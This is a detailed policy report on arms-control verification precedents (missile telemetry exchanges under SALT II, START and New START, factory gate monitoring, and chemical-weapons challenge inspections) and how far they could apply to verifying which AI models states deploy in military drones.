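# Arms-control precedents for verifying software and dual-use capabilities

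## What treaty verification does, and what an AI model is as something to inspect

In arms control, verification is how one state judges whether another is keeping an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union began writing verification provisions into treaties in the late 1950s, and states have since developed ways to check missiles, chemical plants, nuclear material and exported equipment. Much of that effort goes into dual-use items, which are materials, machines or programs with both permitted and prohibited uses. For instance, the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb.

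Arms-control treaties are in decline. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the last agreement limiting US and Russian nuclear arms has expired with nothing to replace it. The experience gained from inspections remains, and some arms-control researchers now ask how much of it would apply to artificial intelligence.

A narrow AI model is built for one kind of task, such as picking out vehicles in a camera image. A general model can do many unrelated kinds, from writing software to planning an operation. Suppose a government declares that a military system it has deployed, such as a drone, contains only a particular narrow model. Another government might want to check this before agreeing to limits of its own. Whether it can do so depends partly on what verification has been able to do in the past and partly on what kind of object a model is.

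### Collecting evidence and judging it

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, divides verification into stages. Treaty language defines what each side may do. Monitoring collects data on what each side is doing, and analysts sort the data and compare sources. Political leaders then evaluate the result and, if they find a breach, decide how to respond. Monitoring only gathers evidence, such as a satellite photograph of a missile outside its declared base. Judging whether the photograph shows a violation is, in the briefing's words, "essentially a political, rather than technical, process".

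Verification also needs less information than intelligence services would like to have. Rose Gottemoeller led the US team that negotiated New START, the 2010 US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. In *The New START Verification Regime* (2020), she writes that a regime gathers only what it needs to monitor the obligations of one particular treaty. This matters for software because an inspector checking whether a drone carries a forbidden model does not need to learn how the permitted one works.

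Most regimes start from a declaration, a party's own statement of what it holds and where. Inspectors can check whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the declared items are as described, and whether it is complete, meaning that the party declared everything it should have. Counting missiles at a listed base tests correctness, but judging completeness requires some confidence about all the places not on the list.

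Until 1991, Mayhew and colleagues write, international nuclear safeguards (accounting, seals, cameras and inspections) had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme outside them. Inspectors learned from Iraq that checking a state's declaration does not show that the declaration is complete. They also had to check for completeness in South Africa, but there the government cooperated. It had dismantled its nuclear weapons and wanted others to believe it, so it gave inspectors "any time, anywhere" access, and they reconstructed the programme's history. Few governments under suspicion would offer that much access.

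### The main tools

The oldest verification tool is national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, used without entering the other state's territory. The first US-Soviet limits on strategic missiles, in 1972, relied on them alone. The negotiators never defined the term, although they defined far more obscure items in meticulous detail, as Krass observed in a 1985 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. They agreed not to interfere with each other's sensors. Gottemoeller gives the example that Russia may not drape nets over its mobile missiles to spoil the satellite pictures. Early treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers largely because these are big enough to count from space.

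Later treaties added regular exchanges of declarations, which the parties used to track each treaty-limited item from when it was first counted until it was destroyed or converted. Inspectors cannot check every item, so they check a selection that the host does not know in advance.

In routine inspections, inspectors visit declared sites to compare what is there with the data. Short notice makes these visits more useful because the host has less time to hide evidence of a violation. In a challenge inspection, a state that suspects a violation can request a short-notice visit to any site, declared or not. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) identified a weakness all these inspections share, describing an on-site inspection as a snapshot of activities at one time and place.

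Continuous monitoring covers the time between individual checks. American teams lived in Votkinsk, a Russian town with a missile factory, and watched the missiles leaving it. By 2009 they had done this for almost 20 years, at considerable expense. Seals, cameras and fixed sensors can do part of this work without resident staff.

Mayhew and colleagues warn that none of these measures is a "golden key". They work in combination. A declaration provides specific claims that satellite images and inspections can disprove, and satellite images may show a truck leaving a site an hour before the inspectors arrive.

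### How much checking is enough

No verification regime catches every violation, so governments need a standard for deciding whether a treaty is worth signing. The usual standard, "effective verification", goes back to Paul Nitze, an American negotiator of the 1980s. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes his definition, which is that if the other side went beyond the treaty "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect this in time to respond and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation".

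US officials had already used much the same standard in the 1970s, when they called a treaty that met it "adequately verifiable." According to the Congressional Research Service, the Reagan administration thought this too lax because it let small breaches pass, and these could do political damage even where they posed no military danger. The "effective" standard was supposed to cover those breaches as well. But when officials testified for actual treaties, the two standards looked alike, and Nitze himself promised the Senate high rather than perfect confidence.

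This standard depends on how large a violation must be to matter and how much time is left to respond to it, and neither is a purely technical question. Krass, in the SIPRI study, traced the dispute over the two words to a disagreement about military doctrine. Someone who thinks a marginal advantage is worthless at high force levels will tolerate more uncertainty than someone who thinks it is worth having. He still concluded, from almost 40 years of experience, that detecting militarily significant violations in time was the only standard that could keep a verification system workable. Nuclear inspectors have an agreed quantity of material to measure against, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI models.

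Timely detection is also useless without a response. The Foreign Service Journal proposed three questions for judging a treaty, one of which was whether remedies could quickly reverse the damage. In a paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms-control specialists, Edward Ifft wrote that responses to violations are probably the weakest part of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

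### What a model consists of

A current AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. In training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's outputs on example data. A comparatively small program then runs the model by combining an input, such as an image or a sentence, with the weights in a fixed series of calculations to produce an output. The same program can usually run many models of similar design, so finding it on a computer reveals little about which model the owner uses. An inspector also can't tell what a model is for by reading its weights, so the practical way to learn what it does is to run it and observe its outputs.

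Training the leading AI models in 2023 already took thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, according to Lamberth and Scharre in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, and the scale has grown since. Running a finished model generally takes far less computing power. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, falls between the two, at a small fraction of the original training cost.

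A developer could fine-tune a general model to answer every input with a vehicle type and nothing else. The model would look narrow in a test, but much of its wider ability might survive in the weights, and further fine-tuning might restore it. Small size and a training history fully known to the inspector are therefore stronger evidence that a model is narrow than its behaviour in a test.

The size of a model is simple arithmetic. Take one with 70 billion weights, each stored in 2 bytes:

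70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140,000,000,000 bytes, or 140 gigabytes.

Engineers can round each weight more coarsely and store it in 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with some loss of accuracy. The same model then takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a pocket drive. Copying it at 100 megabytes a second takes just under six minutes.

By comparison, an image-recognition model with 50 million weights at 2 bytes each takes 100 megabytes, or 1/350 of the compressed general model. Inspectors can use this difference in size, because a computer has to hold most of a model's weights in working memory to run it at a useful speed. A drone with 8 gigabytes of memory is therefore poorly suited to running a 35-gigabyte model. Size is of limited use, though, because a general model with 3 billion weights at 4 bits each needs only 1.5 gigabytes.

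### Copying, updating and hiding

The claim under test is that *a deployed military system contains only the declared narrow model*. For the claim to be correct, the model on board must be the declared one and must be narrow. "Only" also requires completeness, meaning that no other model is stored anywhere in the system. "Deployed" means that all this must be true of units in service and remain true after the inspectors leave. The claim doesn't cover models outside the system, so it could still be true of a drone that sends its camera images by radio to a general model on a distant server.

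Three properties of software make the claim hard to check. The first is **copying**, which undermines the accounts. The owner of a missile that has been cut up needs a factory to replace it, but a file can be duplicated exactly in minutes. Deleting one copy in front of witnesses therefore doesn't show whether others remain, and no one can follow a model from production to destruction as inspectors followed missiles. Copies can also spread against the owner's wishes. Meta tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA, but it leaked onto the internet forum 4chan, as Lamberth and Scharre recount.

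**Updating** can make an inspection's findings out of date. If the difference between a permitted and a banned weapon lies in its software, the owner can install the banned version once the inspectors have left, far faster than anyone could build a missile or an enrichment plant. A single update can also go to a whole fleet. This matters for Nitze's standard because the interval between a trivial violation and a militarily significant one could shrink to hours. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option until someone solves this problem. They suggest either devices that watch continuously for changes or hardware that fixes the permitted program in place. With continuous monitoring, an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could set off the alarm, and the other side might take it for a breach.

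**Hiding** a model is easy because it has no distinctive outward form. It emits no radiation and is stored on the same drives as maps and maintenance records. A "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) describes a similar problem with missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because outside observation cannot always establish which is on board. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles made that distinction unnecessary by banning every ground-launched missile in its range band, whatever the warhead. Lamberth and Scharre suggest a similar ban on all small armed drones, regardless of their software. That would be easier to check, but it would also remove the drones with narrow models that states might want to keep, and the claim under test matters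 only if states keep them.

These properties serve as tests for any practice borrowed from older treaties. A seal, a count or a visit may have worked on missiles because missiles are scarce, slow to alter or hard to conceal. If so, it needs a substitute for that property before it can work on AI models.

### Model, device and data centre

"Inspecting AI" can mean examining any of three things. An inspector who examines a *model* has the file or supervised access to it. She can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the declared one. She can also run the model on test inputs. Both checks help test whether the declaration is correct, but they don't show which model is installed on a deployed drone.

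For that, the inspector must examine the device itself: its storage, memory, ports and radio links. Some chips can provide an attestation, a signed report of what software the device is running, but the inspector then has to trust the chip. Device inspection tests the claim most directly, but it also poses the greatest risk to the host. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that transparency that would reassure a rival may also reveal weaknesses in one's own forces. This concern is acute with software because a flaw found in one drone may exist in every drone of that type.

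A *data centre* is a building full of computers, and a large one is hard to conceal because of the electricity and cooling it needs. Inspecting it can help establish whether someone is training a large model. Lamberth and Scharre think controlling access to computing power is most effective at the training stage and much weaker once a trained model exists. Data-centre inspection is therefore indirect evidence at best for a claim about drones, since a state that never trained a general model could still download one.

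### What different kinds of evidence can establish

No single body of experience covers the whole claim. The records of missile treaties, chemical inspections, nuclear safeguards and export-control visits show what governments have accepted in practice and what inspectors caught or missed, but they deal almost entirely with physical things. The history of checking software and measurement equipment that neither side trusts is closer to the problem of inspecting an AI model. It can show how a party might gain confidence in a machine that its rival built or could have tampered with.

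Comparative studies of many treaties look for the conditions under which states let inspectors in, such as how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions of a technology. The patterns they find in treaties on ships and missiles may not hold for code. Technical studies for AI can show that a method works on particular hardware against particular kinds of cheating, but not that an air force would allow it near its aircraft. A worked example, such as one that follows a hypothetical drone fleet through an inspection from declaration to final judgement, is useful for exposing steps that each separate method leaves to another, though it adds no new facts about the world. One such step is checking that the file in the drone is the same one the inspector approved.

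## The treaty record: missile flight-test data under SALT II, START and New START

During a flight test, instruments on a missile measure such things as its acceleration, its temperature and when its stages separate. The missile transmits these measurements, called telemetry, by radio, and receivers on land and at sea record them. The tester uses the data to learn how well the missile performed, but a rival with its own receivers can also learn a good deal from them. SALT II, START and New START set different rules on how much of the data the rival should get. These rules are the closest precedent in missile arms control for a rule about AI test logs, because telemetry, like those logs, is a record that an owner makes of its own system's performance.

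### SALT II left the judgement to the tester

SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on long-range missiles and bombers, limited the number of weapons and restricted changes to their characteristics. Satellites could count missile silos but could not measure the weight of a missile's payload, so each side wanted the other's flight-test data, or telemetry. The treaty banned the deliberate denial of telemetry, for instance by encrypting it, but only where the denial would impede verification. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the treaty did not specify which data verification needed, so the country conducting the test decided what it could encrypt. If accused of hiding too much, that country could reply that the encrypted data had nothing to do with the treaty, and the accuser could not prove otherwise without decrypting it.

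The rule never became binding because the United States never ratified SALT II. President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979, but in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay considering it, according to the treaty history *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

### START required broadcasts and tapes

START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, no longer let the tester decide which measurements to disclose. During each flight test of a long-range missile, the tester had to take measurements on board and broadcast all of them. The treaty prohibited encryption, jamming and narrow radio beams that only the tester's own receivers could pick up. It also prohibited encapsulation, which means storing the data in a capsule or re-entry vehicle for recovery after landing. The treaty specified the few exceptions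 in detail.

A separate protocol described the exchange of data after each test. The U.S. State Department's version, *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, includes changes made up to May 2002.

Before the two sides exchanged any tapes, each had to demonstrate its tapes and the equipment needed to play them. It had to do this within 120 days of signing the treaty, and again at least 30 days before the first test that used different equipment. If asked, it also had to let the other side acquire the equipment, and had to provide training and spare parts. The annexes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* list the equipment that each country supplied. Russia provided magnetic tape recorders and a unit for decoding the signal, and the American list included an ordinary Panasonic video recorder. The supplier sent a team to install the equipment at a site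 the receiving country had chosen.

After a flight, the tester had 65 days to send tapes, either originals or copies, of everything the missile had broadcast. Each tape came with a summary giving the missile type, the test date and technical details of the recording. The tester also had to identify any gaps or poor-quality stretches and, where possible, explain them.

Such a recording is a stream of ones and zeros, so the tester also had to supply **interpretive data**. These explained how the stream divided into blocks, where each measurement sat within a block and what compression or error correction the missile's equipment had applied. The tester had to name a measurement and explain how to convert it into physical units only if the other side needed it to work out how the missile's stages accelerated, when they separated or when the missile released its re-entry vehicles, the shells that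 protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere. Other measurements could remain unlabelled, so the receiving side might see a number rise steadily through the flight without learning whether it was a temperature or a fuel pressure.

Finally, the tester had to calculate an **acceleration profile**, a list of the missile's acceleration at least five times a second, with a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared. It had to use all the relevant measurements from the flight or, if there were none, its engineers' estimates. The profile normally had to continue for at least ten seconds after the last release, according to the U.S. State Department's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information*, an annex to the protocol. The same annex required the tester to deliver the tapes, summaries, interpretive data and profile together, so the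 recipient could check the tester's calculation against the measurements.

Published copies of the rules give different deadlines for all this. The first Bush administration's commentary on the original protocol, preserved by the Federation of American Scientists as *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, gives 50 days. The State Department text gives 65 and attributes the figure to Agreement No. 35 of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, where the parties settled questions about applying the treaty. So the 50-day deadline came first. The commission could make such changes without a formal amendment if they didn't affect either side's substantive rights. An AI agreement would need a similar body, since file formats and test methods change much faster than tape recorders did.

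The recipient could complain if a tape was incomplete or too poor to process. The original rules allowed 45 days for the complaint and 30 days for the tester to answer with an explanation or, if possible, a new copy. A later agreement extended the time for an answer to 45 days, which explains another difference between the published copies. If the recipient still had 45 days to complain, an answer could arrive as late as 155 days after the flight. This delay was tolerable because missiles take years to develop and remain in service for decades.

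### How acceleration reveals what a missile carries

Telemetry was relevant to two START provisions. The treaty limited throw-weight, roughly the load a missile can send towards its targets. It also assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, which counted against the treaty's overall limit.

Many long-range missiles carry several re-entry vehicles on a dispensing stage, a small powered stage that manoeuvres after the main boosters burn out and releases the vehicles one at a time. The stage's acceleration equals its thrust divided by its mass, so if the thrust stays constant, the acceleration rises when the stage drops something.

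For illustration, suppose the stage accelerates at 0.50 metres per second squared just before a release and 0.55 just after:

mass after ÷ mass before = 0.50 ÷ 0.55 = 0.909

share of mass released = 1 − 0.909 = 0.091, or 9.1%

These figures are hypothetical, and the calculation ignores the small amount of fuel the stage burns during the release. The analyst doesn't need to know the thrust, because it cancels out. To convert the percentage into kilograms, she needs the mass of the stage from other evidence. If the stage and its load weighed 2,000 kilograms before the release, the object weighed about 182 kilograms.

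Analysts can compare later releases with this one. If a second object has the same mass, the acceleration should rise from 0.55 to about 0.61. A rise to only 0.56 would mean the second object had less than a fifth of the first's mass, so it might be a decoy. The stage may also manoeuvre as if releasing a vehicle but drop nothing. Analysts counted these simulated releases too, because they were evidence of how many warheads the missile could carry.

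START required the acceleration profile to be precise only to 0.1, so a profile that just met the standard might not show the 0.05 change caused by the release. The analyst would then need the measurements on the tape. Having both the raw data and the tester's summary was therefore useful even if the tester was honest.

According to the Congressional Research Service, most analysts agree that monitoring flight tests and analysing telemetry gave both sides a better understanding of each other's missiles. This may have discouraged them from assuming the worst.

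### What the tester could hide, and how broadcasts helped authenticate tapes

A tester could encrypt data only in tests of former and retired missile types, and in up to two tests a year of a single existing type. It had to name the existing type in advance and could not switch to another until it retired that one. Even then, it could encrypt only data about the front section, which carries the re-entry vehicles, and only after this section had separated from the rest of the missile. Data on the stages and the dispensing mechanism, which showed what the missile could lift and how many objects it released, had to stay open.

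Encapsulation had a physical justification, because a re-entry vehicle heats the surrounding air so much that charged particles form around it and block radio signals. The tester could store the measurements from this period on board and recover them later. The United States also obtained an exemption for the Minuteman II, an old missile whose re-entry vehicles stored their data throughout the flight, because redesigning it would have been difficult and expensive.

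Stored data were easier to falsify than broadcast data because the monitoring side had not received them during the flight. START therefore required the same re-entry vehicle, when possible, to broadcast its measurements before and after the radio blackout. The vehicle also had to transmit some of the blackout measurements once radio contact returned. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, these broadcasts helped the monitoring side authenticate the tapes. A false recording of the blackout would have had to be continuous with the genuine data from before and after it, and match the blackout measurements transmitted later.

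The same reasoning applies to an ordinary tape. A rival with receivers within range had already recorded at least part of the flight by the time the tape arrived. If the tester had altered a passage that the rival had also recorded, the two versions would differ. The tester could not be sure which passages the rival had, so altering any passage was risky. This check depended on the rival recording the flight before the tester could edit the tape.

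START reduced the opportunities for deception but did not remove them. The testing side decided which measurements to take, and it did not have to fit a transmitter to a re-entry vehicle just to help the other side. Some vehicles also reached the ground before the blackout ended.

### Inspectors at the factory gates

Telemetry showed each side what a type of missile could do, but not how many existed. This was a particular problem with mobile missiles. American satellites could not watch the Soviet factories continuously, and it was hard to tell from their images which of the many vehicles leaving the factories carried missiles. The United States worried that the Soviet Union had produced extra mobile missiles and hidden them.

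The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors count what left the missile factory at Votkinsk, and START continued this arrangement for factories that assembled mobile long-range missiles. Soviet and later Russian inspectors were stationed in Utah, first at a plant that had made rocket motors for missiles banned in 1987 and then, under START, at the plant that produced the first stage of the Peacekeeper, a large American missile.

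The post at the Peacekeeper plant existed largely for reciprocity. Russian inspectors had little to verify there because the United States never deployed mobile long-range missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States nevertheless designated the Peacekeeper as a mobile type to help persuade the Soviet Union to accept American inspectors at Soviet factories. A government that wants access to a rival's AI facilities may likewise have to open one of its own, even if the rival would learn little from it.

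The two sides continued to track mobile missiles after counting them at the gate. They listed the serial number of every mobile missile and announced when missiles moved between sites. Inspectors could visit a base at short notice to check its missiles against the list, and after an exercise they could check that the missiles returning to a base belonged there. Each side had to destroy its retired missiles by agreed procedures. A side could still hide a missile, but it was difficult to bring that missile into the normal force for maintenance or deployment without an inspector finding an unlisted number.

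The Russians left Utah when the United States stopped making Peacekeeper motors, and the Americans closed their operation at Votkinsk in December 2009, as START expired. Its successor, New START, had no gate monitoring. Instead, Russia had to give notice at least 48 hours before a missile left the factory. Critics objected that the United States would lose its independent count and that Russia would supply the list of serial numbers. The American negotiators answered that they already had 15 years of counts to build on, and that Russia was adding only six or seven mobile missiles a year, whereas the Soviet Union had produced dozens.

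An AI model has no equivalent gate, since its owner can copy it anywhere. A hash is also a poor substitute for a serial number. Two missiles of the same type have different serial numbers, so an inspector can tell an undeclared missile from a declared one, but every exact copy of a model has the same hash. An inspector can use a hash to confirm that a drone holds the declared file, but not to find out how many copies exist or where they are. Gate monitoring might still be useful for the drones or the chips inside them, which do have to leave a factory.

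### New START needed less data

Russia strongly resisted any requirement to broadcast and exchange telemetry in New START. It argued that the burden was unequal because Russia was developing new missiles and would reveal new data, while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones. The United States wanted some exchange to continue, and its intelligence agencies had found the data useful under START. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, senior American officials travelled to Moscow in January 2010 and began to resolve the dispute. The United States gave up a general ban on encryption, and Russia agreed to exchange telemetry from a small number of tests.

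Under New START, the two sides exchanged telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five a year each. *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, describes how the launches were selected. Early each year the parties met and agreed on how many of the previous year's launches to cover. Each side then chose which of its own launches to disclose, so it could leave out a revealing test by choosing others. It provided recordings of the chosen launches and the data needed to interpret them.

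This would have been a serious defect in START, but the fact sheet explains why it mattered less in New START. The new treaty did not limit throw-weight. It also did not restrict the development of new missile types, so inspectors did not have to measure a missile's characteristics to tell whether it was new. Telemetry had also helped establish how many warheads START should assign to each type. New START instead counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles, and inspectors could check a sample at the bases, in some cases with radiation detectors. The parties still exchanged telemetry for general openness, but not to verify any limit.

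The value of AI test logs would likewise depend on what the agreement limits. If it restricted only the number of armed drones, sharing test logs for their software might be only a goodwill gesture. If it allowed only drones with narrow models, verification would require evidence about the software, and the owner could not be allowed to choose which evidence to share.

### Suspension, expiry and the search for a successor

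New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The parties extended the treaty by five years in 2021, but President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that he said Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits. But it also stopped the required data exchanges, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports, so the United States lost much of the evidence it would have used to check that promise.

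New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not accept and said he wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused. A day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin's spokesman said that both countries saw the need to start talks quickly. Asked about a reported informal deal to keep to the limits for at least six months, he said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

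If there was such a deal, it had little substance. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, arms-control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) pointed out that it came without verification or agreed definitions. Without a definition of a deployed strategic weapon, each government could decide for itself which weapons counted.

By November 2026 the talks had still not begun. Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, also reported no immediate breakthrough. On 20 November Russia's deputy foreign minister,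 Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds at present for saying that dialogue on nuclear arms control would resume, according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

No US-Russian treaty now requires either country to share flight-test data or leave it unencrypted. The exchanges lasted only as long as both governments wanted them, and they ended when relations were bad and the information would have been especially valuable. An AI agreement that depended on regular deliveries of test logs would have the same weakness.

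### Could the same rules work for AI test logs?

Suppose a government declares that its drones contain only a narrow model for recognising vehicles, and hands over test logs as evidence. The logs list the images given to the model, its outputs and the dates. Some of START's methods would be easy to apply here. The government could explain the format of the logs, supply the program needed to repeat the tests and label only the information that inspectors need. But START tapes were good evidence partly because of facts about missiles that don't all hold for software.

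Under these treaties, the missile tested was much the same as the missile deployed. Missiles of one type share a design, and significant changes to it take years and usually require more flight tests. An AI log describes a model as it was on the day of the test, and the owner could update the whole drone fleet well before a 65-day deadline for delivering the log. To reduce this problem, each log could include the hash of the tested model, and inspectors could compare it with the hash of the file in a drone. They would still need a trustworthy way to read that file, and a match would not show whether the drone held a second model.

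The absence of a missile test was also informative. A military planner would be reluctant to rely on a missile to release ten warheads if it had never released more than three in a test, so the number released in tests was a reasonable guide to the missile's capacity. Such conclusions are much harder to draw about a general model. The model may be able to write software even if its present owner has never tested it for that, and an owner who downloaded it can rely on tests that other people published. A log containing thousands of vehicle pictures shows that the model can recognise vehicles, but does not rule out other capabilities.

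For this reason, the choice of tests matters more for AI than it did for missiles. New START let the tester pick which launches to share data on, which would be close to useless for AI. An owner could run a thousand tests and hand over the five in which the model looked most limited. START avoided this problem by covering nearly every flight, and each side could check the other's compliance because missile launches are visible from far away. Outsiders can't see a test run on a computer in a closed building, so they can't tell how many tests are missing from the log. It would be better for inspectors to choose the inputs themselves and include tasks that a narrow model should fail.

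Verifying AI logs would still require an independent signal that could expose a false one. Under START, anyone forging flight-test data risked being contradicted by what the other side's receivers had already recorded. An AI log is a file that its owner could write without running the model. Recording data-centre traffic might provide an outside signal for a model that runs in a data centre, but not for one on board a drone.

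The owner can partly reproduce START's use of timing by giving inspectors the hash of each log on the day of the test and the log itself later. Inspectors could then detect any later edit because it would change the hash, but the hash would not expose a log that was false from the start or a test that the owner never reported.

Repeating the tests would be stronger evidence. Inspectors could select entries from the log at random, run the same inputs through the declared model and compare the outputs. If one entry in ten were false, checking 44 entries would give them a 99% chance of finding at least one:

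1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.99

If only one in a hundred were false, they would need to check 459. Missile inspectors could not repeat tests in this way, because every flight test uses up an expensive missile, whereas rerunning a small model costs almost nothing. Model inspectors would need supervised access to the model and a computer that both sides trusted. They would also have to fix the settings and any random choices in advance, and allow for small numerical differences between chips.

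Russia's objection to New START would probably come up again in an AI agreement, because a government that develops new models every month would have more to reveal than one that rarely changes its software. New START addressed this by requiring both sides to disclose data from an equal number of flight tests, but it let each side choose which tests. An AI agreement could also require equal numbers of disclosures but let the inspectors choose what is disclosed.

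## The treaty record: chemical industry inspections and the unused challenge inspection

Chemical plants pose a harder dual-use problem than missile factories. Civilian industry has no need for long-range missiles, but waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which attackers used as a weapon in the Syrian war. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, relies mainly on routine inspections of declared plants. It also gives every member the right to demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so.

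### A ban on purposes, with lists for the inspectors

The Convention bans holding toxic chemicals, or the ingredients for them, unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the criterion covers even chemicals that nobody has made yet. Ralf Trapp, a chemist, advised the treaty's negotiators and then worked for its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

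The rule mattered in 2018, when someone poisoned the Russian exile Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. The treaty's lists did not yet include Novichoks, but *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance in the Regime Prohibiting Chemical Weapons* (Trapp and Tang, 2021) points out that the agent was still a chemical weapon because the poisoner used it for a prohibited purpose.

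Routine inspections start from three lists of chemicals, called schedules, because inspectors can't examine intentions at every chemical plant in the world. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, according to the World Federation of United Nations Associations' *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics. Chlorine is on none of the lists, but using it as a weapon is still a violation.

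Governments declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts, along with many other plants that make organic chemicals. OPCW inspectors visit a selection of them, compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and may take samples. If they send samples to outside laboratories, they include control samples with known contents, and a laboratory must pass regular tests to stay in the network. An AI inspectorate could do the same by mixing models with known hidden abilities into the batch it sends to a testing laboratory, to see whether the laboratory finds them.

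Trapp contrasts this system with missile inspections, where inspectors can account for each item. Chemical production is too large and varied for that, so inspectors rely on risk assessment and spot checks, and reserve item-by-item accounting for declared weapons and specialised production equipment. AI models are even less suited to such accounting because they are so easy to copy.

An AI agreement could also combine a broad ban with a narrower inspection list. It might ban certain military uses of any model but inspect only systems with enough memory to run a large one. The test of types and quantities could apply to a model's size, since a very large language model does not fit the declared purpose of recognising vehicles, whatever the government says it intends. But even a small general model may have military value, whereas a chemical arsenal usually has to weigh tonnes to be militarily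 useful.

### A challenge inspection from request to report

A challenge inspection is for suspicions that routine visits can't settle. Article IX of the treaty (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) encourages members to ask each other for an explanation first, and a member that is asked has 10 days to answer. The accuser can also put the question through the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing committee of 41 states, but it can request an inspection without trying either route.

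Only a member state can request a challenge inspection. The OPCW's staff may not start an investigation, however credible an allegation looks, as OPCW (2025) reminded its members in an October statement. The state sends its request to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. It must name the country to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of site, the suspected violation and "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion. It can give the exact location later.

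The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

Most of the remaining deadlines come from Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which is on the same site. In this table, "arrival" means the inspection team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport, and "host" means the state under inspection.

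| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receiving it |
| Council votes to stop the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request |
| Host learns the location of the site | At least 12 hours before arrival |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
| Host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after arrival |
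| Host brings the team to the perimeter | 36 hours after arrival, or 24 for a declared facility |
| Talks at the site over a disputed perimeter end | 72 hours after the team gets there |
| Host gives access inside the perimeter | 108 hours after arrival |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours in total, unless the host agrees to more |
| Team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to its usual workplace |
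| Host receives the draft final report | 20 days after the inspection |
| Team submits the final report | 30 days after the inspection |

The accuser draws the requested perimeter on a map. The line must run at least 10 metres outside any building and must not cut through a security fence. The host can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole of the requested area. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's line becomes final. The host therefore has some control over where the inspectors stand but cannot exclude the suspected building from the inspection.

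Once the team reaches the perimeter, it secures the site by photographing and logging traffic at the exits. The inspectors may search departing vehicles within negotiated limits, but not the people leaving or their private cars. They may also work in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter, where they can take air, soil and waste-water samples.

The slowest permitted timetable gives the host 120 hours, or five days, between learning the location and opening the site:

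12 hours' notice + 108 hours after arrival = 120 hours

The treaty is stricter for most declared facilities, limiting the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan at the perimeter to three hours.

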